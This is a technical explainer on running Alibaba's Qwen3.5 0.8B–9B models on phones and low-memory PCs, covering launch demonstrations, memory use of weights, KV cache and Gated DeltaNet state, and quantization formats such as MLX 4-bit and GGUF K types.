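# Running Qwen3.5 small models locally on phones and low-memory PCs

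## The March 2026 release and the first phone demonstrations

The Chinese company Alibaba released four small language models, Qwen3.5-0.8B, 2B, 4B and 9B, on 2 March 2026. Anyone can download them and run them without a server on their own laptop or, for the smaller sizes, their phone. Alibaba had released the larger Qwen3.5 models, with up to 397 billion parameters, over the preceding weeks.

VentureBeat reported on release day that the models are licensed under Apache 2.0, which lets people use them commercially, change them and redistribute them without paying royalties. The files are publicly available on Hugging Face and ModelScope. All four models accept images as well as text. Each also comes in a base version, which hasn't had the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the model card (the description page) for the 2B base version, Qwen, Alibaba's model team,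 recommends it for fine-tuning and experiments and rules out "direct interaction", so a file with "Base" in its name will probably work poorly in a chat app.

### The terms that come up throughout

The number in each model's name is its rounded count of parameters, or weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. "2B" means about two billion. Qwen's official 2B file is 4.55 GB and stores each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so it holds nearly 2.3 billion weights.

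A model processes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The 2B has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens. In prefill, the model reads the prompt, many tokens at once. In decode, it writes the answer, usually one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. The two phases run at different speeds, so a tokens-per-second figure is hard to interpret without knowing which phase it describes. Mirai, which makes software for running models on Apple chips, lists its 4-bit version of the 2B at 429 tokens per second in prefill and 44 in decode on the A18 Pro, the chip in the iPhone 16 Pro. At those rates, the model takes about 2.4 seconds to read a 1,024-token prompt and 5.8 seconds to write a 256-token answer.

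All four are dense models, which use every weight for every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights. Early coverage often got this wrong. VentureBeat described the small series as part mixture-of-experts, and a post on DEV Community, a site for programmers, credits the same design for a small model's quality. The confusion probably comes from a paragraph of highlights that Alibaba included verbatim in the model cards for both the 2B and the 4B. Qwen's layer-by-layer specification in the 4B card lists only ordinary feed-forward layers and no experts. *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, also classes all four as dense. This matters a good deal on a phone because the processor has to go through nearly all the weights for each token of the answer.

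Context length is the maximum number of tokens, prompt and answer together, that the model can take into account. For these models it is 262,144, or roughly 200,000 English words, though a phone will rarely get near that limit. Alibaba advises anyone who runs out of memory to shrink the context, but for the 4B it also recommends keeping at least 128,000 tokens so that the model has room to reason, and phone users can't really do both.

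In thinking mode, the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. This mode is on by default in the 4B model but off in the 2B, so two people who installed different sizes of Qwen3.5 may see quite different behaviour.

A runtime, such as llama.cpp or Apple's MLX, which is made for Apple chips, is the program that loads a model file and computes the answers. Phone apps add a chat screen on top. Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits than the original 16, which shrinks the file but makes the model somewhat less accurate. For example, Robin1333k's 6-bit conversion of the 2B base model for Apple devices, *Qwen3.5-2B-Base*, reduces it from 4.55 GB to about 1.5 GB. Artificial Analysis noted that, as of 5 March, Alibaba had published its own 4-bit GPTQ files for the larger models but not for the small ones. Most of the files people run on phones are therefore conversions made by others,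 and two "4-bit" files of the same model may behave differently.

### How Alibaba pitched each size

Zuo repeated the pitch in English within hours in *Qwen3.5 Small*, a launch post on the product-listing site Product Hunt. Zuo described the 0.8B and 2B models as small and fast, for edge devices (phones, sensors and other hardware at the user's end of the network). He or she presented the 4B as a base for lightweight agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks by calling tools) and the 9B as coming close to much larger models. The Chinese developer community 魔乐社区 divided the models the same way, recommending the two smallest for mobile and internet-of-things devices and for live interaction where delay is a nuisance.

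Neither version mentions batteries. VentureBeat wrote the often-repeated line that the 0.8B and 2B models suit devices "where battery life is paramount" in its summary of the release. TechEBlog published a similar line that also mentioned memory. This is a journalist's reasonable interpretation of "edge devices", not a claim by Alibaba that the models use little battery power.

Alibaba's documentation was more modest still. DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5-2B*, a hosting company's page that reproduces the model card, lists the intended uses as prototyping, task-specific fine-tuning, and other research or development, and cites the model's size as the reason. The same sentence appears in noizu's *Qwen3.5-0.8B*, a user's copy of the smallest model's card, but not in the 4B card. The launch coverage described the two phone-sized models as ready to use on phones, but their cards presented them mainly as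 models to experiment with and adapt.

The coverage was favorable. Elon Musk commented on the models' "impressive intelligence density". Paul Couvert, who teaches AI skills online, told followers that the 0.8B and 2B models were suited to phones and that all four would run on any laptop. Karan Kendre, a developer, ran the models on an M1 MacBook Air, and Xenova, a developer at Hugging Face, noted that they could run in a web browser. VentureBeat collected the last three reactions on the first day, before anyone had much time to test the models.

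### Two iPhones, two models

Two demonstrations from the first two days did most to spread the idea, and retellings tend to merge them.

On 2 March, Adrien Grondin posted a demonstration on X of the 2B model running on an iPhone 17 Pro. His post, reproduced by Rocky (2026) in *Qwen3.5 Small Model Series Unveiled!*, specifies 6 bits and MLX but does not name an app. The app was very likely Locally AI, which runs on iPhones and iPads. This is an inference from Product Hunt, where Grondin launched the four models inside Locally AI and answered users' questions on the app's behalf. hunted.space's *Locally AI + Qwen* confirms that he was behind the launch. A separate source, Lifeboat's *Alibaba’s Qwen 3*, describes the same 6-bit demonstration as running in airplane mode.

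On 3 March a user of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, described running the 4B on an iPhone 17 Pro Max in another app, PocketPal. AI Productivity's *Qwen 3.5 4B Runs on iPhone 17 Pro Max via PocketPal* summarises the thread. The user asked questions to test the model's depth of knowledge and multi-step reasoning, and thought the answers were much better than expected for its size. Other iPhone owners in the comments broadly agreed, and some compared the 4B with other small models on the same phone. AI Productivity doesn't give the bit width or speed, so this test is harder to reproduce than Grondin's.

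An account that puts the 2B on a Pro Max has mixed up the two. TechEBlog instead put the 2B on an "iPhone 17", a cheaper phone with less memory than the Pro. gentic.news' *Edge AI Breakthrough* (2026) is a long article based on a post from the X account @kimmonismus about the 2B on the iPhone 17 Pro. It promises "instantaneous responses" but includes no timings.

Reports from other phones followed. A commenter on Product Hunt had the 2B interpreting images on an iPhone 16 Pro and called it "astonishing". AI Productivity's *Qwen 3.5 0.8B Runs on a 2019 Samsung Galaxy S10e* gives a second-hand report of the smallest model working on a seven-year-old phone with a Snapdragon 855 chip. For readers with ordinary phones, this is more useful than news about a new Pro Max, because it suggests that the 0.8B can run on much less powerful phones.

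In July 2026, PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) presented a 27-billion-parameter model intended for the iPhone 17 Pro, the same phone that had run a 2B model in demonstrations four months earlier. The new model is based on the later Qwen3.6 and is compressed to 3.9 GB by storing little more than one bit per weight.

### What "runs in 8 GB" refers to

Another claim that circulated alongside the iPhone posts was that the models work offline in 8 GB of memory. General press reports made the offline part of this claim. *Alibaba launches Qwen 3.5 AI models for edge devices* (Çıtak, 2026) described local computation on consumer hardware but gave no memory figure. Geeky Gadgets, drawing on tests by Better Stack, wrote about running the 0.8B and 2B models on older laptops and smartphones.

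The 8 GB figure appears mostly on pages by people who convert the models or explain how to install them. Four of these pages are specific enough to check. Two are download pages for conversions of the 4B model, apexlearn's *BECoach-Qwen3.5-4B-4bit-mlx* and Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 4B MXFP4*. The other two are the DEV Community post and an explainer by the software company MindStudio.

| Where | Model and format | The 8 GB in question |
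|---|---|---|
| apexlearn | 4B, 4-bit, for MLX | Memory of an iPhone 15 Pro or 16 Pro |
| Hugging Face | 4B, MXFP4 (a 4-bit format), about 3 GB in use | Memory of an M1 MacBook Air |
| DEV Community | 4B, 4-bit | Minimum memory of a phone |
| MindStudio | 4B, 4-bit, a file of 2.5–3 GB | Memory of an iPhone 15 Pro |

All four refer to the 4B at 4 bits and to the device's main memory. On iPhones and on Macs with Apple's chips, the processor and the graphics unit share one pool of memory, so the difference between system and graphics memory hardly matters. It matters a lot on a PC with a separate graphics card, which has its own, usually smaller, memory. Sources mention graphics memory chiefly for the 9B, and their figures vary. Neowin's *You can now run local AI models on your phone* gives at least 5 GB, while Rocky lists a card with 12 to 24 GB or else an ordinary laptop. The 5 GB figure presumably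 covers the 4-bit weights with little to spare.

The 9B is unlikely to run well on an 8 GB phone. The DEV Community post lists 12 GB as the minimum, and Grondin offered the 9B only on certain iPads. Some guides also get the model sizes wrong. MindStudio describes an 8B that Alibaba never released in this series, and Digital Applied's *Qwen 3.5 Small Models* (2026) lists five sizes, three of which (1.5B, 3B and 5B) do not exist. Memory figures from such guides need to be checked against a second source.

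Artificial Analysis also uses the 8 GB figure in its later phone tests, *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference*, where it counts a model as small if it fits in 8 GB after quantization, with room for 8,000 tokens of context. That limit applies to the model. The phones in those tests have 12 GB, as do both iPhones in the March demonstrations, so neither demonstration tested an 8 GB device. Among the early posts, the closest to such a test is the comment about the 2B on an iPhone 16 Pro.

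### What a demonstration leaves open

A clip of a phone answering questions in airplane mode shows that the model file fits in memory, the runtime supports the model's design, and the answers come from the phone. This was useful to know less than a day after the model's release, because new designs often need new code before any app can load them.

A demonstration that lasts a minute or so shows very little about what the phone is like to use, because a phone that starts cool may slow down once it heats up. One Product Hunt commenter rightly asked Grondin how fast the 4B and 9B models drain the battery in long sessions, and whether older iPhones throttle (slow themselves down to shed heat). When another user asked about speed and memory, Grondin, who has an app to promote, recommended the latest iPhones and added that older ones work well too, but gave no figures.

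A few good answers also can't establish accuracy. Grondin's post said that Qwen3.5 "beats models 4 times its size", but whether that is true of the 2B depends on which model it is compared with. The 2B ties with another developer's 7B model on Artificial Analysis' overall index, but in Alibaba's own model card it trails Qwen3-4B-2507, an older Alibaba model twice its size, on most of the text tests. The Reddit user's impressions of the 4B deserve a bit more weight because the user chose questions the model could get wrong, but the questions came from one person and the answers weren't scored.

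Grondin listed the ability to switch reasoning on and off as a selling point, but reasoning has a problem that a short clip would be unlikely to show. In the model card, which DeepInfra reproduces, Alibaba warns that the 2B is more prone than the other Qwen3.5 models to thinking loops, in which it keeps reasoning and may never reach an answer. Alibaba suggests that developers watch the output as it arrives and interrupt the model when this happens, but on a phone the user has to do the watching.

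Neowin was an early sceptic. It accepted that the 2B model runs on iPhones and Android phones, for free and with no data leaving the device, but advised most people not to bother and recommended it to enthusiasts. It said the 2B could manage simple chat at best and couldn't match cloud models at hard reasoning, complex code or writing. It also warned that setting the model up in an inference app "isn't straightforward" and that running it will "absolutely chew through your battery life".

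The complaint about set-up looks the weakest, because Locally AI lets the user pick a size and download it, and AI Productivity describes PocketPal as usable without technical knowledge. The complaint about ability is fair for the 2B, though Neowin didn't consider the 4B, which had impressed the Reddit user. VentureBeat wrote that the 0.8B and 2B could summarise video offline "without taxing battery life", while Neowin predicted the opposite for the 2B. Neither published a measurement. Neowin's guess is more plausible for long sessions, because a dense model keeps the chip and memory busy for every token it generates, but only a test on a named phone can show how many percentage points of battery an hour of chat uses.

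## What takes up memory when a model runs

A running model needs memory for its weights, the KV cache, the state of its Gated DeltaNet layers, the vision encoder and working buffers. Alibaba's model cards give enough detail to calculate the first three for the 2B and 4B models.

| Part | Size in bytes | Grows with the context? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8 | No |
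| KV cache | full-attention layers × 2 × KV heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens | Yes |
| Gated DeltaNet state | DeltaNet layers × value heads × key size × value size × bytes per number | No |
| Vision encoder | as for weights | No, but each image adds tokens to the context |
| Working buffers | no general formula | Depends on the runtime |

File sizes are in GB, or billions of bytes. Cache and state sizes are in binary units, which give rounder numbers. A KiB is 1,024 bytes, a MiB is 1,024 KiB, and a GiB is 1,024 MiB, or about 1.07 GB.

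### Weights and the vocabulary table

At the context lengths most phone users will choose, the weights take up more memory than the cache and state together. Halving the bits per weight roughly halves the memory they need. Qwen's 16-bit file for the 2B model is 4.55 GB, which includes more than the part of the model that handles text.

The number of weights in the text part of the 2B model can be calculated from its specification. Each of the model's 24 layers ends in a feed-forward network. NVIDIA's *Qwen 3.5 / 3.6*, a page of developer documentation, gives the network's type as SwiGLU, which uses three matrices. Each matrix has 2,048 × 6,144 weights, so the feed-forward networks hold about 906 million in all. The attention and DeltaNet parts of the layers add roughly 470 million and the vocabulary table adds 509 million, for a total of about 1.88 billion. A text-only conversion by litert-community,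 a Hugging Face account that prepares models for Google's LiteRT-LM runtime, stores most weights in one byte each and comes to 1.97 GB, which agrees well with this count.

The other 0.39 billion weights in Qwen's file belong to the vision encoder and a small module for multi-token prediction, an optional feature that speeds up generation by predicting several tokens ahead.

The vocabulary table holds a large share of a small model's weights. It has 248,320 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary plus some padding, and each row is as long as the vectors that pass between the layers. Qwen gives that length as 2,048 for the 2B and 2,560 for the 4B. The 2B's table therefore has 248,320 × 2,048 = 508.6 million weights, which is about 27% of the text model and takes 1.02 GB at 16 bits. The 4B's table has 636 million weights, or about 15% of roughly 4.2 billion. The share is probably highest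 in the 0.8B, whose text model has only 752 million weights according to *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026).

The 2B and 4B models each use their embedding table for two things. They look up the row for each incoming token, and to choose the next token, they multiply the final vector by every row to get a score for each candidate. Qwen tied the two uses, meaning that one copy of the table serves both. Without tying, the 2B would need another 509 million weights.

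The 9B probably doesn't save memory by tying its input and output tables. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* documentation lists default settings with 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and no tying. These defaults probably match the 9B, which is mentioned in a code example beside them. The page compares them to the 27B, but that model has twice as many layers. If the 9B does use these settings, its two tables together hold about 2 billion weights.

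The vocabulary is probably this big because Qwen wants to cover many languages; it advertises 201 languages and dialects. A larger vocabulary generally splits text into fewer tokens, which saves time and cache memory, but someone who writes only in English still has to load the whole vocabulary.

### Why these four sizes are dense

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The mixture-of-experts description in the model cards' highlights paragraph probably misled early coverage, but it is accurate for some of the larger models. NVIDIA lists the 35B-A3B, 122B-A10B and 397B-A17B as mixtures of experts, and the 27B as dense, like the four small models. The number after the "A" is how many billion weights the model uses per token.

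The 2B model's weight count also indicates that it has no set of experts, because one ordinary feed-forward network per layer already accounts for its size.

Trilogy AI's *Qwen 3.5 Brings Native Multimodality and Long Context to Small Open Models* correctly labels all four sizes as dense, but still mistakenly describes expert routing as part of what the release brings to small models. It also warns that experts may become too alike "at small scales", which can't happen in a dense model because it has no experts.

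A mixture-of-experts model does less computation per token than a dense model of the same size, but it must still store every expert because the router may pick any of them. At 4 bits, the 35B-A3B needs about 17.5 GB for its weights, although it uses only about 1.5 GB of them for each token. For someone choosing a phone model, the difference between dense and mixture-of-experts models of the same size is therefore mainly speed. A reader who mistakes the 4B for a mixture of experts will estimate its memory about right but expect it to run much faster than it can.

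### Three DeltaNet layers to one full-attention layer

Before its feed-forward network, each layer has a part that brings in information from earlier tokens. Qwen3.5 uses two kinds. Qwen writes the 2B's layout as six repeats of a group, in which three Gated DeltaNet layers come first and one full-attention layer follows. That gives 18 DeltaNet layers and 6 full-attention layers. The 4B repeats the group eight times, for 24 and 8. (The cards list the full-attention layers as "Gated Attention" because they also have a gate on their output.)

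The smallest model also has 18 layers without full attention and 6 with it. *TinyCeNN-LM* (2026), a study that replaces some of the model's attention layers, lists the full-attention layers as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23, counting from zero.

In a full-attention layer, each token produces a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. The layer compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, then blends their values, giving the most weight to the closest matches. Runtimes keep the old keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, so that the layer doesn't have to compute them again for each new token.

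A DeltaNet layer also makes a query, a key and a value for each token, but it discards the key and value after merging them into a fixed-size block of numbers. The block takes up as much memory after ten tokens as after 100,000.

The layers are stacked, and each full-attention layer can reach every token in the context, so Trilogy AI is wrong to warn that recall may suffer in parts of the text that no full-attention layer covers. It also illustrates the memory savings with a 32-layer model that has 4 full-attention layers. The 4B and 9B have 32 layers, but 8 of them use full attention, so their caches are twice as large as that example implies.

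### How fast the KV cache grows

Sebastian Raschka's *kv cache calculations* shows the arithmetic for dozens of models, assuming 16-bit numbers. For each token, each full-attention layer stores one key and one value per KV head (a head is one of several attention units that work in parallel in a layer). The DeltaNet layers add nothing to this count.

The 2B has 6 full-attention layers, each with 2 KV heads of 256 numbers, so each token adds:

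6 layers × 2 (key and value) × 2 heads × 256 numbers × 2 bytes = 12,288 bytes = 12 KiB

The 4B has 8 full-attention layers with 4 KV heads each, so its KV cache takes 32 KiB per token. The table compares both models with hypothetical versions that use full attention in every layer.

| Design | Per token | 4,096 tokens | 32,768 tokens | 262,144 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 12 KiB | 48 MiB | 384 MiB | 3 GiB |
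| 2B, full attention in all 24 layers | 48 KiB | 192 MiB | 1.5 GiB | 12 GiB |
| 4B | 32 KiB | 128 MiB | 1 GiB | 8 GiB |
| 4B, full attention in all 32 layers | 128 KiB | 512 MiB | 4 GiB | 32 GiB |

Qwen3 8B, from Alibaba's previous generation, does use full attention in all 36 layers. By Raschka's count, its KV cache needs 144 KiB per token, or 4.5 GiB at 32,768 tokens. The cache for Qwen3.5 9B probably takes the same memory per token as the 4B's, since Hugging Face's default settings also give the 9B 4 KV heads of dimension 256.

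The hybrid layout keeps the cache small, and so does sharing keys and values between query heads. The 2B's full-attention layers have 8 query heads but only 2 KV heads, so four query heads share each set. If each query head had its own set, the cache would be four times as large. Both savings are built into the model, so users don't have to turn them on.

The cache takes up little memory in a chat of a few thousand tokens. It takes up much more with long documents and in thinking mode, because the reasoning is stored in the cache like any other text. Qwen recommends keeping at least 128,000 tokens of context for the 4B, which would need about 4 GiB of cache at 16 bits. That is more than the model's weights take up at 4 bits, and too much for an 8 GB phone. The 2B would need about 1.5 GiB for the same length.

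Raschka estimates his figures from the architecture and warns that real memory use is usually higher because runtimes pad their allocations and keep extra buffers. It can also be lower, since some runtimes can store the cache in fewer bits.

### How a Gated DeltaNet layer updates its state

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, introduced this type of layer. In Qwen3.5's version, each head keeps a grid S of 128 × 128 numbers, which acts as a small memory. For every token t, the head computes a key k (the address to write to), a value v (the content to write) and a query q (the address to read from). It also computes two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, α, sets how much of the old memory survives, and the second, β, sets how strongly to write the new value. The gated delta rule is:

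Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

The head's output is oₜ = Sₜ qₜ. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and kᵀ is the key written as a row, so that v kᵀ forms a full grid. If S′ stands for the faded memory αₜ Sₜ₋₁, the same rule reads:

Sₜ = S′ + βₜ (vₜ − S′kₜ) kₜᵀ

The head first multiplies the whole grid by α, which slightly weakens everything stored in it. It then looks up the value the weakened grid holds at the new key, S′k, and subtracts this from the new value. It adds a fraction β of the difference to the grid at that key. Finally, it multiplies the updated grid by the query and passes the result on.

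Suppose each value is a single number, the grid returns 10 for some key, the new value is 5, α is 0.9 and β is 0.5. Fading first reduces the 10 to 9. The new value is 4 less than that, and the head writes half of that correction, so the grid now returns 7 for that key. If β were 1, it would return exactly 5. The arithmetic is exact because the layer scales every key to length 1. Content at unrelated keys, those at right angles to the new one, fades but doesn't otherwise change.

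Earlier designs did only part of this. Plain linear attention adds v kᵀ for every token, so old and new values at the same address are added together. Mamba2 fades the whole memory at each step but doesn't correct individual entries. The original DeltaNet corrects entries but has no quick way to clear the memory when the subject changes. Yang and colleagues combined fading with correction.

The size of the state follows from the head counts. The 2B has 16 value heads in each DeltaNet layer:

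18 layers × 16 heads × 128 × 128 numbers × 4 bytes = 18 MiB

The 4B has 24 DeltaNet layers with 32 value heads each, and their state takes up 48 MiB at four bytes per number. Each layer has only 16 key heads, so each key head serves two value heads. The four-byte size is the 32-bit setting in Modular's *pipelines.architectures.qwen3 5*, which documents another runtime. A runtime that stores the state at 16 bits needs half as much memory, and Trilogy AI's figure of about 32 KB per head is based on 16-bit storage.

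Each DeltaNet layer also stores data from the last few tokens for a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens before the update. vLLM's *qwen3 5*, reference material for a server runtime, includes the convolution's width of 4 tokens among the settings that determine the state's shape. The stored data adds less than 2 MiB to the 2B model's memory use and about 3 MiB to the 4B's, even at 32 bits.

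The DeltaNet state takes up the same amount of memory however short the chat is. In the 2B, the state for the 18 DeltaNet layers is 18 MiB. If those layers used full attention instead, their cache would grow by 36 KiB per token and reach 18 MiB at 512 tokens, so DeltaNet saves memory only in contexts longer than that. The break-even point for the 4B is also 512 tokens. At 32,768 tokens, the 2B's state is still 18 MiB, while full attention in those layers would need more than 1.1 GiB of cache.

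### What a fixed-size state can lose

A grid with 128-number keys can hold at most 128 keys at right angles to one another. Any further keys must overlap with earlier ones, so reading one entry also returns traces of others. The model has many such grids and presumably learns in training to use them efficiently, but a long document contains far more detail than they can hold separately.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect on a 1.3-billion-parameter model with only Gated DeltaNet layers. They hid a number in ordinary essays and asked the model to retrieve it. It succeeded 92% of the time in texts of about 4,000 tokens but 30% of the time at 8,000. They had trained the model on 4,000-token texts, so the unfamiliar length probably explains some of that drop. When they hid a long random identifier instead, which is harder to retrieve, the success rate fell from 84% at 2,000 tokens to 28%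 at 4,000, a drop that unfamiliar length can't explain because the model had trained on texts that long.

On six tests of retrieval from real documents, the DeltaNet-only model averaged 30.6%, compared with 37.0% for a comparable model with full attention and 39.0% for a hybrid of DeltaNet and attention layers. The hybrid's attention layers could attend to only the latest 2,000 tokens, but the test texts were no longer than that, so the limit had no effect. The DeltaNet-only model beat the full-attention one on general language tests, so its weakness seems confined to looking up exact details.

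The ratio of the two layer types matters for the same reason. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compares models with different ratios. General language performance barely changed, but adding full-attention layers raised recall scores from between 0.1 and 0.35 towards the 0.42 of a full-attention model. At a three-to-one ratio, most designs matched or came close to that score, and Gated DeltaNet's recall peaked.

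*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training Qwen3.5, also calls three to one the best compromise, because one to one wastes cache and seven to one loses recall. Ling 2.5, a much larger model that Raschka describes in *hybrid attention*, does use seven linear layers for every attention layer. That ratio would halve the 2B's cache to 6 KiB per token. For short chats on a phone, it would save a few dozen MiB, which hardly seems worth worse recall.

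Better update rules haven't removed the need for attention so far. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separates the erasing and writing steps and raises the average recall score of a model without attention from 28.1 to 29.9. Adding attention layers to the original Gated DeltaNet raises the score to 39.1.

The DeltaNet layers also help the model recall information from the prompt. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models a list of eight word pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one of the values. In the 9B model, the answer first became readable at a full-attention layer about 60% of the way up. When they replaced the output of the three DeltaNet layers just below it with output from a prompt about a different word, the model gave that other word's value in 99 of 100 cases, because those DeltaNet layers prepare the question that the attention layer uses to look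 up the answer.

Disabling those three layers didn't change the 9B's answers because later layers made up for the loss, but disabling the corresponding DeltaNet layers in the 0.8B cut accuracy from nearly perfect to 13%. The 0.8B has fewer layers to compensate, so heavy quantization might hurt its recall sooner, though the experiment didn't test that.

DeltaNet's fixed-size state also limits what an app can reuse. A KV cache holds separate entries for each token, so software can drop some of them. *TokenGate* (2026) does this with the 2B model to save memory, but only in the full-attention layers. A DeltaNet state merges all the tokens so far, in order, so software can't combine states saved for separate passages. *Glance* (2026), a document-ranking system built on a 9B model with the same three-to-one layout, therefore has to process the selected passages again. It can still save the state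 at the end of a shared opening and start several continuations from copies. Similarly, when a user edits an earlier message, a chat app must process the conversation again from the start unless it saved a copy of the state from before that message.

### The vision encoder and the tokens it adds

The encoder turns an image into vectors that the language model can process alongside text. The models still include this encoder, although some coverage presents Alibaba's training on text and images together as doing away with a separate vision component. A newer version of Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* documentation says the encoder reuses the design from the earlier Qwen3-VL.

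In the 2B, the encoder and the multi-token module together take about 0.8 GB at 16 bits, which could instead hold more than 60,000 tokens of cache. Someone who only wants text needs neither. litert-community left both out of its conversion, and Qwen documents a text-only option for the vLLM runtime that skips the encoder to make room for more cache.

Using the encoder also takes up context. By default, the encoder cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token. A 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image therefore becomes 1,024 tokens, which take 12 MiB of cache in the 2B and 32 MiB in the 4B. A full-resolution phone photo would need roughly ten times as many tokens if the app didn't shrink it first.

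### Working buffers

A runtime needs memory for intermediate results while it computes, and the amount depends on how its developers wrote it. For example, the model predicts the next token by scoring each of its 248,320 vocabulary entries, and these scores take about 1 MB at 32 bits. Computing them for every token of a 1,024-token prompt would take about 1 GB of memory. Generating text requires only the last token's scores, and Hugging Face points out that computing just those can save a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large. By comparison, one set of intermediate values inside a feed-forward network of the 2B model takes about 25 MB for the same prompt.

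The DeltaNet layers can also add to the buffers. They need specialised code to run efficiently, and Hugging Face's library switches without warning to operations that are slower and use more memory if two optional packages are missing.

Running a model on a graphics processor can use even more memory. litert-community's 8-bit file of the 2B model used about three and a half times as much memory on an iPhone 17 Pro's graphics processor as on its main processor, mainly because that version computes its intermediate values at 32 bits. The runtime also sets aside memory for every prompt length it has prepared for, including lengths the user never needs. For the 4B model, litert-community had to prepare fewer lengths to stay under the memory limit at which a 12 GB iPhone shuts an app down.

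## Quantization and what it costs

A small model's weights use more memory than any other part, so their bit width largely determines which phones can load it. Quantization replaces Qwen's 16-bit weights with small integers. Using 8 bits barely reduces quality, 4 bits usually lowers scores on hard tests by a few points, and 2 bits can ruin a model this small. Quality can also vary considerably between files that different people make from the same weights, depending on how they round them.

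### Rounding a group of weights

The usual method cuts each weight matrix into groups of 32, 64 or 128 neighbouring weights and rounds each group on its own scale. Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues (2026), in *QUASAR*, give the standard recipe before improving on it. The group's smallest weight becomes the offset b. For n bits, the scale s is the step between neighbouring levels:

s = (largest weight − smallest weight) ÷ (2ⁿ − 1)

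Each weight w becomes an integer q between 0 and 2ⁿ − 1:

q = (w − b) ÷ s, rounded to the nearest whole number

The file keeps the integers, the scale and the offset, and the runtime restores each weight when it needs it:

w ≈ s · q + b

Suppose a group has eight weights, the smallest −0.30 and the largest 0.45. At 4 bits there are 16 levels, so s = 0.75 ÷ 15 = 0.05 and b = −0.30.

| Weight w | (w − b) ÷ s | Stored q | Restored s·q + b | Error |
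|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| −0.12 | 3.6 | 4 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| −0.04 | 5.2 | 5 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| 0.01 | 6.2 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 0.08 | 7.6 | 8 | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| 0.17 | 9.4 | 9 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| 0.26 | 11.2 | 11 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| 0.45 | 15.0 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

No error can exceed half a step, here 0.025. At 2 bits the same group would have four levels, −0.30, −0.05, 0.20 and 0.45. The three weights from −0.12 to 0.01 would all become −0.05, and the three from 0.08 to 0.26 would all become 0.20. Going from 4 bits to 2 makes the step five times as large, so rounding error rises steeply at low bit widths.

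At any bit width, one unusually large weight makes rounding coarser for every weight in its group. If the last weight were 1.20 instead of 0.45, the 4-bit step would double to 0.10, and both −0.04 and 0.01 would round to zero. Small groups limit the damage because an outlier affects only its own group.

### Why "4-bit" means 4.5 bits or more

The scales and offsets take up space as well. A common setting in MLX is a group of 64 weights with a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset:

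(64 × 4 + 16 + 16) ÷ 64 = 288 ÷ 64 = 4.5 bits per weight

A 4-bit file would need 5 bits per weight with groups of 32 and 4.25 with groups of 128. By the same arithmetic, an 8-bit file with groups of 64 needs 8.5 bits per weight, but mlx-community's *Qwen3.5-9B-MLX-8bit* averages about 8.86. This is consistent with about 5% of the weights, presumably the vision encoder, still being at 16 bits.

Parts left unquantized take up a larger share of a smaller model. TerminatorPower's *Qwen3.5-2B-4bit* is a copy of mlx-community's 4-bit 2B model, offered for the iPhone app Vanta. It uses groups of 64, includes the vision encoder and takes up about 1.75 GB. The text model's 1.88 billion weights need only 1.06 GB at 4.5 bits each, and the other 0.69 GB is about what the vision encoder needs at 16 bits. The "4-bit" file therefore averages more than 6 bits per weight. It is larger than the 6-bit conversion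 of the 2B base model, which is about 1.5 GB and apparently has no encoder. Users short of storage should compare file sizes and check for image support rather than rely on the number of bits in the name.

### GGUF types and calibration data

In a GGUF file's name, the number after the Q is the nominal bit width. The simplest types, Q8_0 and Q4_0, store weights in groups of 32, each with one 16-bit scale and no offset, so they use 8.5 and 4.5 bits per weight.

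The K types store the groups more compactly. In Q4_K, eight groups of 32 form a block of 256 weights. Each group has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit offset, and the block has two 16-bit numbers that set the range of those scales and offsets. The total is again 4.5 bits per weight, so Q4_K gets the precision of small groups in the space that larger groups would take.

Q4_K_M is a recipe for a whole file. It stores most tensors (the model's separate weight matrices) as Q4_K and some in a higher-precision type. The K recipes give extra precision to sensitive parts such as the vocabulary table (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026, *Saying, Not Knowing*). A Q4_K_M file of the 4B averages about 5.1 bits per weight, partly because that table is so large.

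The plain recipe treats an error in one weight as no worse than the same error in another. But a weight that multiplies large inputs affects the answer more. To find those weights, the maker of a GGUF file can run sample text through the original model and record how large the inputs to each weight tend to be. The result is an importance matrix, or imatrix. The quantizer then picks each group's scale and offset to make the weighted error small:

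Σ hᵢ (wᵢ − s·qᵢ − b)²

Here hᵢ is the importance of weight i. The best scale may clip an outlier if the outlier has low importance and clipping it gives the other weights finer steps.

Counathe and colleagues measured how much this helps on Gemma-4 E4B, a small Google model. The model averaged 38.1 on ten hard tests at 16 bits. A Q4_0 file made by plain rounding averaged 30.6, and one made with an imatrix averaged 35.2. So calibration recovered more than half of the loss, with almost no change in file size. If only one of two 4-bit files lists an imatrix, that file is usually the better choice.

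Another family, the IQ types, saves more space by using uneven levels or preset patterns of weights, but these types can run more slowly. Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* (2026) puts the slowdown at 5–10%, but Hob-forge's *Qwen3.5-4B-Instruct-GGUF* reports that IQ4_XS generated answers about three times slower than Q4_K_M on an RTX 5070 graphics card.

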